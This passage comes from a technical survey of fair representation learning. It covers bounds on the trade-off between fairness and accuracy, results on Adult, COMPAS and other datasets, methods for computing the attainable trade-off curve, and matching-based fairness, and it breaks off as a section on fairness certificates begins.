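Without exact parity, the route from b₀ to b₁ has an extra stage, from r₀ to r₁. The length of that stage is the parity gap, so

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |b_0 - b_1| - \Delta_{DP}$$

The parity gap is never larger than the total variation distance between the groups' codes, which gives a second version:

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |b_0 - b_1| - d_{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The first inequality is stronger for any particular classifier, but the second holds for every vendor. An owner who knew the distance could therefore apply the second inequality before releasing the codes. If the distance were 0.05 in the loan example, no vendor could have a joint error below 0.15.

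Zhao and Gordon also prove versions of the bound that use the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances. These are much weaker when the codes match closely. For Adult's base rates and perfectly matched codes, the Hellinger version gives a minimum joint error of only about 0.015, compared with 0.197 for the total variation version.

### The minimum on Adult

In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. A classifier that satisfies parity must therefore have a joint error of at least 0.197, so its error rate must be at least 9.85% for at least one sex.

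The limit on ordinary accuracy is much weaker, because joint error weights the sexes equally and 67.3% of the people are men. With perfect information, the most accurate way to reach parity would be to label 31% of each sex as high earners. The classifier would then make no errors on men but would wrongly label 19.7% of women as high earners. The overall error would be 0.327 × 0.197, or 0.064, so the theorem does not exclude a classifier with perfect parity and 93.6% accuracy.

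Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network, trained with no fairness penalty, had a joint error of 0.275, well above the bound of 0.197. The theorem therefore allows a classifier with perfect parity to have a lower joint error than this network, so it does not explain why errors increased when they added an adversary. The bound matters most when the features predict the label almost perfectly, and Adult's features do not. The actual loss of accuracy depends on how much the features reveal about each group, which is why later researchers computed exact trade-off curves.

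The bound can also be zero when parity greatly reduces accuracy. Rychener and colleagues give an example in which two groups have equal base rates, but the most accurate classifier accepts far more people from one group than from the other.

### What the adversary cost

Zhao and Gordon trained the network again with an adversary, using four weights for the adversary's loss. The last row and the last column below follow from the base rates and the parity gaps:

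| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Joint error | Difference in error rates | Parity gap | Minimum joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 0.169 |
| "Low income" for everyone | 0.246 | 0.423 | 0.197 | 0 | 0.197 |

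With a weight of 5, the parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.032, while the overall error rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' crude alternative replaces a random share of predictions with the more common label. It would have to replace 83% of them to reach the same gap, and the error would then be about 0.231.

Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.004. That reduction may be noise, since the standard error of a parity gap is about 0.006 with a test set of 15,060 people. An owner who tried only the largest weight would greatly overestimate how much accuracy must be lost to get close to parity.

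Errors also increased more for women than for men. The sums and differences in the table imply that with a weight of 5, the error rate rose from about 8.0% to 9.5% for women, and from 19.5% to 20.1% for men. This difference is partly obscured in overall accuracy because there are twice as many men.

Zhao and Gordon conclude that the experiment agrees with their theory. The results satisfy the inequality, but every joint error is far above the minimum it sets. Any other explanation for a trade-off would fit the results equally well.

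### Predicting a low income for everyone

The last row of the table is a baseline for any accuracy reported on Adult. A program that uses no features and predicts a low income for everyone is 75.4% accurate on this version of the data. Its parity gap is zero, and so is its equalized odds gap, because it never identifies a high earner of either sex.

We can therefore judge a method's loss of accuracy more fairly by how much of the ordinary network's advantage over this program it keeps. The ordinary network's error rate is 8.9 percentage points lower than the program's. A network trained with an adversary weight of 5 keeps 90% of that advantage, and one trained with a weight of 50 keeps about half.

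In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Adult, the MMD penalty reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 81.9%, a loss of more than a third of the model's advantage over a constant prediction.

The joint error shows the weakness of the constant prediction more clearly than accuracy does, because it weights women and men equally. But it doesn't show whether a low error rate for women comes from predicting a low income for nearly all of them, the problem that Ding and colleagues found on Adult. Reporting the share of high earners that the classifier finds in each group would show this.

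### Whether matched codes equalise error rates

Accuracy parity means that a classifier has the same error rate in both groups. Unlike demographic parity, it allows a perfect classifier whatever the base rates are. Zhao and Gordon argue that matching the groups' codes helps to achieve it, and prove the following limit:

$$|e_0 - e_1| \le n_0 + n_1 + d_{TV}(P_0, P_1) + \delta$$

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lowest error rates any classifier could achieve in each group using the same inputs. The term δ measures how often the best classifiers for the two groups disagree about the same person. If the label is almost perfectly predictable and the same rule works for both groups, matching the codes does force the groups' error rates to be close.

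These conditions do not seem to hold on Adult. The parity gap fell by 85% between the first and fifth rows of the table, but the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.112. Zhao and Gordon describe this difference as gradually decreasing, although it was lowest at weights of 1 and 5 and rose again at 50. They attribute the slow decrease to noise in the data and to differences between the best rules for men and women.

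The noise alone probably makes the limit too loose to be useful. If the ordinary network is close to the best possible classifier, n₀ and n₁ add up to nearly 0.275, more than twice the difference they are supposed to limit. Removing information from the codes can only increase n₀ and n₁.

In the extreme case where everyone gets the same code, the codes match perfectly and the best rule is the same for both sexes, so the last two terms are zero. But the noise terms add up to 0.423, and the actual difference in error rates is 0.197, much larger than with no adversary. Matching codes therefore does not guarantee accuracy parity.

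### Matching codes within each label

One response to the lower bound is to choose a different target. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) matches the groups separately within each label, as LAFTR does for equalized odds. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, so this target does not force a loss of accuracy when perfect prediction is possible.

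Their method, CFAIR, uses two adversaries, one for each label, where LAFTR uses one. It also trains the predictor to minimise the balanced error rate (the false positive rate plus the false negative rate) instead of the total errors that ordinary training minimises. In practice, it weights each person's log loss by the inverse of their label's frequency, so an error on a high earner in Adult counts about three times as much as an error on a low earner.

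#### How much parity remains

If the groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the share of each group that the classifier accepts is

$$r_s = b_s \cdot TPR + (1 - b_s) \cdot FPR$$

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

$$\Delta_{DP} = |b_0 - b_1| \cdot |TPR - FPR|$$

The parity gap is therefore at most the difference in base rates. On Adult, a classifier with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1 would have a parity gap of about 0.1.

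Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lower bound on joint error vanishes under equalized odds. Strictly, it is zero only for a perfect classifier, because a less accurate one has a smaller parity gap, which makes the bound positive. But their main point is correct, since equalized odds does not rule out a perfect classifier.

Some information about S stays in the codes. Even if the codes match exactly within each label, the total variation distance between the groups can still be as large as the difference in base rates. On Adult, someone could then guess a person's sex from the codes with a balanced accuracy of up to 60%. An owner could therefore use this method to keep a promise of equal error rates, but not a promise to remove S.

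#### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Under equalized odds, the difference in the groups' error rates also has a simple form:

$$|e_0 - e_1| = |b_0 - b_1| \cdot |FPR - FNR|$$

where FNR is the false negative rate. Ordinary training on Adult produces few false positives and many false negatives, since high earners are only a quarter of the data. The balanced loss brings the two rates closer together, which reduces the difference between the sexes.

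The experimental results are consistent with this. On Adult, CFAIR at its largest adversary weight reduced the difference in error rates almost to zero, while the difference stayed around 0.12 for every other method, including LAFTR and a version of CFAIR with an ordinary prediction loss. But CFAIR's joint error rose considerably, because finding more high earners required wrongly labelling many more low earners, who are far more numerous.

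Zhao and colleagues also used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida. The label is whether a person reoffended within two years, and S is race. The base rates are 0.400 for white defendants and 0.529 for Black defendants, so any classifier that satisfies demographic parity has a joint error of at least 0.129. Because 47% of all defendants have a positive label, balancing the loss changes little. CFAIR reduced all three gaps and had the smallest increase in joint error, although every method lost some accuracy.

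#### Equalized odds can be expensive too

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints* that for some data, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is trivial. Equal opportunity is weaker than equalized odds, so changing the fairness criterion does not always avoid the loss of accuracy.

For example, suppose a bank has two groups of 100 loan applicants, and 30 in each group would repay. The bank knows exactly who would repay in the first group but has no useful information about anyone in the second. Without a fairness requirement, it approves those 30 in the first group and refuses everyone else, which is 85% accurate.

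Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups. For every three repayers the bank approves in the first group, it must approve ten people at random in the second, of whom on average three repay and seven default. Compared with refusing everyone, this removes three errors in the first group and adds a net four in the second. Refusing everyone is therefore the most accurate choice under equal opportunity, with 70% accuracy. Parity reduces accuracy less, because the bank could approve the 30 repayers in the first group and 30 people at random in the second, and be 79% accurate on average.

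The base rates are equal in this example, so Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero. The loss of accuracy comes entirely from the bank's lack of information about the second group, and it would shrink if the bank collected better information.

### If the recorded labels are biased

Another response is to question the labels. All the errors above are measured against recorded labels, and if those labels are biased, a fairer classifier can look less accurate than it is, as in Rychener and colleagues' example.

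In the bank example, the recorded base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in each group would really repay, but past lenders wrongly recorded 20 of the second group's repayers as defaulters. A bank that approves all 60 real repayers in each group has perfect parity and makes no real mistakes, yet its joint error measured against the records is 0.2, the theorem's minimum. A bank that reproduces the records perfectly has a measured error of zero, but it refuses 20 people who would repay.

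The theorem still holds here, because it sets a minimum on disagreement with whichever labels the owner uses. But the records look the same whether the second group really repays less often or past lenders recorded its members unfairly, so more data of the same kind will not help the owner decide between the two.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this with simulations in which they knew the unbiased labels. They trained classifiers on labels they had biased against one group, then scored each classifier against both the biased and unbiased labels. Some of the data was entirely artificial. For the rest, they treated COMPAS's recorded labels as correct, added bias, and selected test data in which both races had the same base rate.

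As in most published experiments, the fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when measured against the biased labels. But they were more accurate than an ordinary classifier when measured against the unbiased labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more bias. One fair classifier also used unlabelled data, with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. It stayed close to parity even when the training data contained too few positive examples from the protected group, while two others overcorrected and favoured that group.

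These results depend on the assumption that the groups' true base rates are equal. In the comments that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, a reviewer called the need for fair unlabelled data a critical limitation and objected that the experiments were synthetic. COMPAS is a real dataset, but the bias in its labels was artificial, so the experiments show the effect of this kind of bias but not how often it occurs in real labels.

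### If the features are worse for one group

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) make a related argument in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, but they assume that the labels are correct. They attribute the bias to the features, which may separate qualified from unqualified people less well in a disadvantaged group. They use equal opportunity as their fairness criterion and assume equal base rates, so their trade-off has a different cause from Zhao and Gordon's.

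In their example, the feature is an exam score. In the advantaged group, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people score 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each of these four subgroups, and half of each group is qualified.

The best pass mark for the advantaged group is 2, which misclassifies 2.3% of both qualified and unqualified people. For the disadvantaged group, the best pass mark is 2.5, which misclassifies 6.7% of each. Qualified people in the disadvantaged group are therefore almost three times as likely to fail. Lowering that group's pass mark to 2 removes this gap, but then 15.9% of its unqualified people pass, and its overall error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

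Dutta and colleagues prove that there are always "ideal" distributions for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In this example, if the disadvantaged group's unqualified people also scored 0 on average, the pass mark of 2 would be best for both groups. Dutta and colleagues argue that researchers should measure accuracy on such ideal data.

This is less convincing than the argument about labels. Ideal distributions can exist without describing real people, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that several such distributions may fit. If the labels are correct, the 15.9% of unqualified people who pass are real mistakes, and an employer or lender will bear their cost.

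Their practical suggestion to add informative features is stronger. A new feature improves predictions for the disadvantaged group exactly when it contains information about the label that the existing features lack. In their example, they add a second test on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. This lowers the disadvantaged group's error rate under equal opportunity from 9.1% to about 7.3%. The extra information reduces the accuracy actually lost to fairness, without assuming anything about ideal data.

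### When base rates really differ

Wick and colleagues accept that if groups really differ, enforcing parity can reduce true accuracy. They showed this on COMPAS by repeating the test without making the base rates equal. Enforcing parity at first lowered accuracy, even when measured against the labels they treated as correct, and improved it only after they had added a lot of label bias. They leave practitioners to decide which assumption fits their data.

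In Zemel and colleagues' version of the Health data, S is whether a person is over 65, and the difference in base rates is fairly clearly real, because older people do go to hospital more often. Forcing equal predictions would underestimate older people's need for care, overestimate younger people's, or both, and correcting the records would not remove these errors.

COMPAS is a harder case because some of the recorded difference between racial groups could come from where the police patrol, and we can't tell how much from the dataset.

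Adult falls between these cases. The income difference between men and women is real in the sense that the survey recorded what people earned, even if discrimination caused part of it. If a vendor wants to predict income, parity makes the predictions less accurate. If the vendor uses income as a substitute for ability, the label may be unfair, and the measured loss of accuracy is a poor measure of how well the classifier identifies able people. The right way to measure the loss therefore depends on the decision the vendor is making.

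### Tests with less biased labels

Testing the argument on real data requires two labels for each person, one biased and one less so, and few datasets have both. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used one of 856 school pupils. They trained classifiers on people's guesses about how the pupils would do, then scored the classifiers against the pupils' actual results. Using real people's guesses makes this test more realistic than a simulation, but the dataset is small, and Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

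*How to be fair?* (2024), a study of biased labels and biased selection, argues that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false because researchers measure both on biased data. That conclusion is too broad, because in cases like hospital stays the label records the outcome that matters.

Fairness methods also do not reliably correct for bias in the training data. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, added label bias and under-representation to the training data of several datasets, including Adult and German Credit, and left the test data unchanged. Many standard fair classifiers became much less accurate and fair as the bias increased. A plain logistic regression trained on the original data often beat them on both measures. A few simple methods still performed well, including reweighing, which gives some training examples more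 weight than others.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed the labels of 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's positive examples to negative. Even the 20% change could noticeably affect fairness, and label bias did considerably more harm than under-representation. On a limited budget, checking labels may therefore help more than collecting more records of the same kind.

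*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property taxes, also supports improving the data. It cites studies that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for existing bias. It mostly discusses differences in error rates between groups, which better data can reduce without contradicting Zhao and Gordon's theorem. Under demographic parity, however, better features cannot bring the joint error below the difference in base rates. Only changing the labels or the base rates themselves can lower that minimum.

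## Computing the best attainable balance of fairness and accuracy

Zhao and Gordon's bound limits the accuracy of every classifier that satisfies demographic parity, but it does not show how close a real encoder can come to that limit. To find out, an owner needs the trade-off curve, which gives the highest accuracy attainable at each permitted level of unfairness.

Researchers usually approximate the curve by training one method many times with different penalty weights, so the result depends on the method's faults as well as the task's difficulty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues cite a survey that counted 341 fair learning algorithms, and instead seek the limit that no model can exceed. As recently as 2026, Wilms and Heitz described the space of possible trade-offs as poorly understood in *Fairness vs Performance*.

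### A curve with no encoder to train

Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, a paper presented at NeurIPS in 2025, compute the curve without training an encoder. They measure unfairness by the total variation distance between the groups' codes. For each permitted distance γ, they look for the code with the lowest error:

$$E(\gamma) = \min_{Z:\; d_{TV}(P_0,P_1)\le\gamma} \mathbb{E}\big[h(P(Y=1 \mid Z))\big], \qquad h(p) = \min(p,\,1-p)$$

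If a share p of the people with the same code have a positive label, h(p) is the error rate of the best guess of their label.

Searching every possible code is infeasible, but two structural results make the problem small. The factorization lemma shows that an encoder gains nothing by distinguishing people in the same group who have the same probability of a positive label. For example, if two women have different records but the same probability of earning more than $50,000, then for any code there is another that treats them identically and is at least as accurate and as fair. The 1,157 features of the Health data therefore reduce to one number per person, the probability of a positive label.

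People in the same group who have the same probability form a "kind". By the invertibility theorem, a value of an optimal code never needs to cover more than one kind from each group. If a value covers two kinds from the first group, the owner can split it into two values, one for each kind, and divide the second group's people at that value between the new values in the same proportions. The distance between the groups stays the same, and predictions from the new code are at least as accurate because it carries more information.

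Kozdoba and colleagues then sort the probabilities into bins, so that each group has a finite number of kinds. Each code value z corresponds to a kind u from the first group and a kind v from the second. The unknowns are $a_z$ and $b_z$, the shares of the two groups that receive that value. If $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the groups' shares of the population, and $\rho_u$ and $\rho_v$ are the two kinds' probabilities of a positive label, the problem is to minimise

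$$\sum_z m_z\, h\!\left(\frac{\alpha_0 a_z \rho_u + \alpha_1 b_z \rho_v}{m_z}\right), \qquad m_z = \alpha_0 a_z + \alpha_1 b_z$$

subject to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |a_z - b_z| \le \gamma$$

The shares for each kind must also add up to that kind's share of its group. The program allows five code values for every pair of kinds, because the best code may mix some pairs in more than one proportion. With 20 bins, there would be 2,000 code values and 4,000 unknowns, however many people or features the dataset has.

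### A small example

Suppose two groups of equal size apply for loans. In the first group, half the people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and half have a 0.6 chance. In the second group, half have a 0.8 chance and half have a 0.1 chance. Three points on the curve are:

| Permitted distance | Best code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One value for the 0.9s and 0.8s, another for the 0.6s and 0.1s | 75% |
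| 0.2 | As above, but two fifths of the 0.6s get a value of their own | 77% |
| 0.5 | All the 0.6s get a value of their own | 80% |

When the permitted distance is zero, a bank can't distinguish an applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying from one with a 0.1 chance. It treats both as having a 0.35 chance and refuses them. As the permitted distance grows, fewer of the applicants with a 0.6 chance are paired this way, so more of them get loans.

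The base rates are 0.75 and 0.45, so under parity, Zhao and Gordon's bound requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.30. That would allow 85% accuracy, but the best attainable under parity is 75%. Without the parity requirement, the bank could reach at most 80%, so parity lowers its best accuracy by five points.

### What the owner loses by releasing a code

Kozdoba and colleagues prove that, when performance means accuracy, this curve is identical to the one for classifiers under demographic parity. A yes-or-no decision is a code with two values, and the distance between the groups' codes is the parity gap. An owner who knows the vendor's task could therefore release the best fair decision, which would be as accurate as that of a trusted bank with the original data. Under parity, the cost of mistrust described by McNamara and colleagues must come from tasks the owner did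 not plan for.

An encoder built for many tasks may fall below the curve for one label even if it is well trained. It keeps information that is not needed to predict that label, and this information can use up part of the permitted distance.

Earlier methods for computing the curve, including Wang and colleagues', also start from the probability of each label, but they depend on special properties of accuracy. Kozdoba and colleagues' method works with any concave measure, such as log loss, although they have developed it only for two groups and mostly for yes-or-no labels. For classifiers, *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (2026) instead solves a convex optimisation problem over the rates of correct and incorrect decisions.

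### How trained methods compare

To apply the method to real data, Kozdoba and colleagues train boosted decision trees separately on each group and adjust the predicted probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the people given a probability of 0.7 have a positive label. They then solve the discrete problem for each value of γ. All their experiments together took less than a day on a desktop computer.

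They compared the curve with five ways of learning fair codes, including the sigmoid metric and Fair Normalizing Flows, on Health and on two versions of ACSIncome, one for California and one for the whole United States. The computed curve was at least as accurate as the trained codes at almost every level of unfairness. The paper gives this comparison as a graph, so readers can rank the results more reliably than they can measure how far the trained codes fall short.

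No method could lie above an exact curve, so any result above the computed curve must come from noise in the test data or an error in the curve.

Kozdoba and colleagues also tested two fair classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and a law-school dataset. FairGBM trains boosted trees under fairness constraints, and the other classifier chooses a separate cut-off for each group. Both were considerably less accurate than the curve. This is surprising for the separate cut-offs, because the most accurate classifier under parity also works this way, accepting the people in each group with the highest probabilities of a positive outcome. The shortfall must come from poorer probability estimates, cut-offs chosen for another purpose, or a curve that is too high.

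### Errors in the curve

The method assumes that the estimated probabilities are right and that the encoder receives S for every new person. If the encoder cannot use S, the attainable curve may be lower.

Errors in the estimated probabilities can move the curve in either direction. Suppose the estimator in the loan example cannot separate the second group's two kinds, so it gives everyone in that group a probability of 0.45. That probability is correct on average, but the computed accuracy under parity falls from 75% to 60%. An encoder that did separate them would then appear to exceed the limit by 15 points. If the estimator is instead overconfident and replaces 0.8 and 0.1 with 1 and 0, the computed accuracy rises to an unattainable 82.5%.

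The solver is a smaller source of error. Because the objective is concave, the program could stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, which would make the curve too low. Kozdoba and colleagues saw no sign of this, and a slower branch-and-bound search could rule it out. They also report that repeated runs gave identical results, so the calculation is stable, but this doesn't show how much the curve would change with a new sample of people.

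### Curves with and without the label

In *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) distinguish two limits on the balance of fairness and accuracy. The data-space curve is the best that an encoder can do when it receives only the features X, such as the pixels of a photograph. The label-space curve is the best that an imaginary encoder could do if it received the true label Y and the sensitive attribute S. Reaching the region between the curves would require more informative data, and no encoder can go beyond the label-space curve.

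For demographic parity with two groups, the label-space curve follows from the base rates. On Adult, the curve's accuracy at a parity gap of zero is the 93.6% worked out earlier. For equalized odds, the curve is flat at 100% because a perfect classifier has no equalized-odds gap.

Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate both curves with a system called U-FaTE. A neural network extracts features from the data, and a second stage turns them into a code by maximising

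$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{Dep}(Z, Y) - \lambda\,\text{Dep}(Z, S)$$

Dep is a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence. For equalized odds or equal opportunity, the program measures the dependence on S among people with the same label. The second stage has an exact solution, so it needs no adversary. The program alternates between the two stages and repeats this for different values of λ to trace a curve.

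#### Trained encoders

One test used FairFace, a set of face photographs. The task was to identify a person's sex, and S was race, with seven groups. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the fairness gap in percentage points:

| Method | Trained for equal opportunity | Trained for parity |
|---|---|---|
| ARL (adversarial) | 93.4%, 1.3 | 92.5%, 6.1 |
| FairHSIC (kernel penalty) | 91.0%, 1.3 | 91.4%, 5.9 |
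| OptNet-ARL (adversarial) | 92.9%, 1.7 | 93.3%, 5.8 |
| Data-space estimate | 96.2%, 0.3 | 94.4%, 3.1 |
| Label-space estimate | 100%, 0 | 100%, 3.1 |

For parity, the existing methods were only one to three points less accurate than the data-space estimate, but their fairness gaps were nearly twice as large. Dehdashtian and colleagues found no real trade-off on this task, so better training could have improved both accuracy and fairness.

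On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and on census records from Washington State, by contrast, the data-space curve for equalized odds and equal opportunity was about 20 points of accuracy below the label-space curve when large gaps were allowed, and about 40 points below when they were not. Strict fairness therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 points when the encoder used the actual features. Dehdashtian and colleagues argue that these two criteria are more practical than parity because they do not force a loss of accuracy, but that is true only of an encoder that is given the label.

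#### Pretrained image models

Dehdashtian and colleagues also tested more than 1,000 pretrained image models without adjusting them for these tasks. Over 100 were CLIP models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. On CelebA, where the task was to detect high cheekbones and S combined sex and age, the CLIP models were inaccurate and very far from the data-space curve. The other 900 or so models had learned from labelled images. With a simple classifier trained on their codes, the best of them reached the curve, but only at its unfair end, with parity gaps of more than 20 points and equalized odds gaps of more than 11.

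Some of these models exceeded the data-space curve for equalized odds on FairFace. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to the extra images the models were trained on. But they define the curve as a property of the underlying population, not of any training set, so a model that receives the same photographs cannot beat the best possible encoder for them, whatever data it was trained on. More likely, the estimated curve is too low.

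Dehdashtian and colleagues accept that both estimates are probably below the true curves, because U-FaTE isn't guaranteed to find the best encoder. But they estimated the curves on all the available data, without holding any back for testing, so memorised answers may have made the estimates too high. If they scored the other methods on new images, part of the shortfall in the table is due to ordinary overfitting.

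### Moving scores to a common distribution

The problem has an exact solution when the prediction is a quantity, such as a salary or a grade. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) ask how to reach a strict form of parity, in which the whole distribution of predictions is the same in every group, with the smallest increase in squared error. In *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020) independently found a similar result that also covers predictions with several components.

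Let f* be the most accurate prediction without a fairness requirement, and $\nu_s$ its distribution in group s, which makes up a share $p_s$ of the population. Any fair predictor g gives all groups some common distribution ν. To produce it, the owner has to move each group's scores from $\nu_s$ to ν. The squared Wasserstein distance $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared movement that achieves this, so

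$$\min_{g \text{ fair}} \mathbb{E}\big[(f^* - g)^2\big] = \min_\nu \sum_s p_s\, W_2^2(\nu_s, \nu)$$

The distribution that minimises the right-hand side is called the Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. When predictions are single numbers, the optimal way to move each group's distribution to the barycentre preserves everyone's rank within their group. The fair prediction for someone at the 84th percentile of their group is therefore the weighted average of the scores at the 84th percentile of every group.

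Take two equally large groups whose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 2. The barycentre has a mean of 1 and the same spread, so the owner adds 1 to every score in the first group and subtracts 1 from every score in the second. Someone at the 84th percentile, who would have scored 1 or 3 depending on their group, now scores 2. The alternatives cost more:

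| Common distribution | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Barycentre (mean 1, standard deviation 1) | 1 |
| The first group's distribution | 2 |
| A score of 1 for everyone | 2 |

Moving each score halfway, by 0.5, halves the difference in means and adds 0.25 to the squared error. Moving it the rest of the way adds another 0.75, three times as much.

The barycentre adds the least error overall, but if the groups differ in size, it changes each score more in the smaller group. If 80% of people are in the first group, the barycentre's mean is 0.4, so the majority's scores rise by 0.4 and the minority's fall by 1.6.

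Kozdoba and colleagues' problem also becomes an optimal transport problem when γ is zero. The transport cost of giving two people the same code is then the error from treating them as one person with their average probability. If squared error replaces the error rate, sharing a code adds $\alpha_0\alpha_1(\rho_u - \rho_v)^2$ to the error, and the solution gives each pair the barycentre's prediction.

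#### From theory to data

In practice, Chzhen and colleagues take any trained model and adjust its scores using each group's percentiles. This step needs data from people whose S is known, but it doesn't need their labels. They assume that S is available for each new person and that the scores in each group have a continuous distribution. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks any ties.

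If the original model is inaccurate, the adjusted predictions are still nearly fair but may have more error than necessary. Chzhen and colleagues measure unfairness as the largest parity gap that any single cut-off on the score could produce. They prove that its expected value is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where N is the number of unlabelled people in the smaller group. This limit is about 0.06 with 10,000 people and 0.19 with 1,000.

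They tested the method on five datasets. In one, a random forest predicted crime rates in American communities, and S marked the communities with a larger Black population. Unfairness fell from 0.45 to 0.08, while squared error rose from 0.020 to 0.033. For student grades, unfairness between the sexes fell from 0.45 to 0.02, and squared error rose from 3.59 to 4.18. Averaged over all five datasets, the method had about 12% more error and 53% less unfairness than a leading alternative for random forests. Since neither method was better on both measures, these averages do not show which one was closer to the best curve.

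### Two models at the same point

The curve shows only accuracy and unfairness, so very different models can share a point on it. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that every model with the same score distribution in each group implicitly pairs people across groups. When the groups are the same size, ranking each group by score and matching people with the same rank gives the pairs. Paired people get the same score but may have nothing else in common.

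For example, suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In each group, 50 people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 50 have a 0.5 chance, and half of each set are under 40. Both of these models approve everyone with a 0.9 chance, then choose among the others:

| Model | Others approved in the first group | Others approved in the second group | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the 25 under 40 | the 25 under 40 | 70% | 0 |
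| B | the 25 under 40 | the 25 aged 40 or over | 70% | 0 |

Both models are on the best attainable curve. But among applicants under 40, model B approves everyone in the first group and only half of the second, a gap of 0.5, while model A has no gap. Pairing people who get the same decision from model B would require matching people from different age bands in at least 50 of the 100 pairs. The curve does not capture this difference because the factorization lemma treats people in the same group with the same probability as interchangeable.

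#### Choosing the pairs first

Kim and colleagues turn this observation into a measure called matched demographic parity. If T is a rule that matches each person in group s with someone in the other group, s′, the measure is the average difference between their scores:

$$\Delta_{MDP}(f, T) = \mathbb{E}_s\,\big|f(X, s) - f(T(X), s')\big|$$

A small value for any matching rule guarantees a small difference between the groups' average scores and a small Wasserstein distance between their score distributions. As with the Wasserstein critic, it does not guarantee a small parity gap after applying a cut-off to the scores.

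The owner chooses a matching rule and then trains a classifier with this measure as a penalty. Kim and colleagues recommend the rule that minimises the average squared distance between matched people's features. They prove a limit on unfairness within any subset of people, which is tighter when matched people's features are closer. The limit also depends on how much the two groups differ within that subset, which the owner cannot control.

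They tested this on Dutch census records, with gender as S. All the models had the same overall difference in average scores, 0.12, but their parity gaps varied by marital status:

| Method | Gap among married people | Gap among unmarried people |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction (reweighted training) | 0.258 | 0.061 |
| Penalty on average scores | 0.372 | 0.131 |
| Adversary | 0.237 | 0.095 |
| Matching | 0.204 | 0.068 |

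An owner who checked only the overall difference would have seen no reason to avoid the model with a gap of 0.372.

Matching on features can reduce accuracy, because the closest person in the other group may have a different label. On the Adult dataset, with a parity gap of 0.054, adding the label to the matching distance raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.0% and lowered the average difference in error rates from 0.027 to 0.020, but the matched people were less alike.

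The experiments also show roughly how much accuracy fair codes lose. On Adult, with a difference in average scores of about 0.06, the matching classifier was 83.5% accurate, against 82.3% for LAFTR and 82.0% for the sigmoid metric. On the other three datasets, it was 0.1 to 2.2 points more accurate than LAFTR. The matching classifier uses the original features and protects only its own predictions, so the gap in accuracy includes the accuracy lost by making a code that other vendors can use.

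Kim and colleagues' rule depends on how the owner measures distance between people, the same judgement that Dwork and colleagues found hard to supply. Units affect this distance, so if a bank recorded income in dollars and age in years without rescaling them, the rule would match people almost entirely on income.

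## Guaranteeing a limit on unfairness for any later classifier

Kim and colleagues' matching rule limits unfairness in the predictions of one classifier. An owner who releases latent codes needs a limit that covers any classifier trained on them later. Low parity gaps on a few test classifiers are poor evidence that such a limit holds.

In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with a code for the Health data, where S was whether a patient was over 60. A small neural network trained on the code was 79.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 0.262. They then trained 24 more classifiers on the same code, half to be accurate and half to guess S. Some of the accurate classifiers had larger gaps than the first network, and those trained to guess S could have much larger ones. All 24 had gaps below 0.391, a limit the researchers had calculated from the codes alone.

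Routine data preparation can make S recoverable from a code that seemed to hide it. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) examined adversarially trained codes from which a classifier could not recover S. After they rescaled each number in the code to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as many vendors would, an equally simple classifier recovered S easily.

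### What a certificate must contain

A certificate is a number T, calculated from a sample of people, for which

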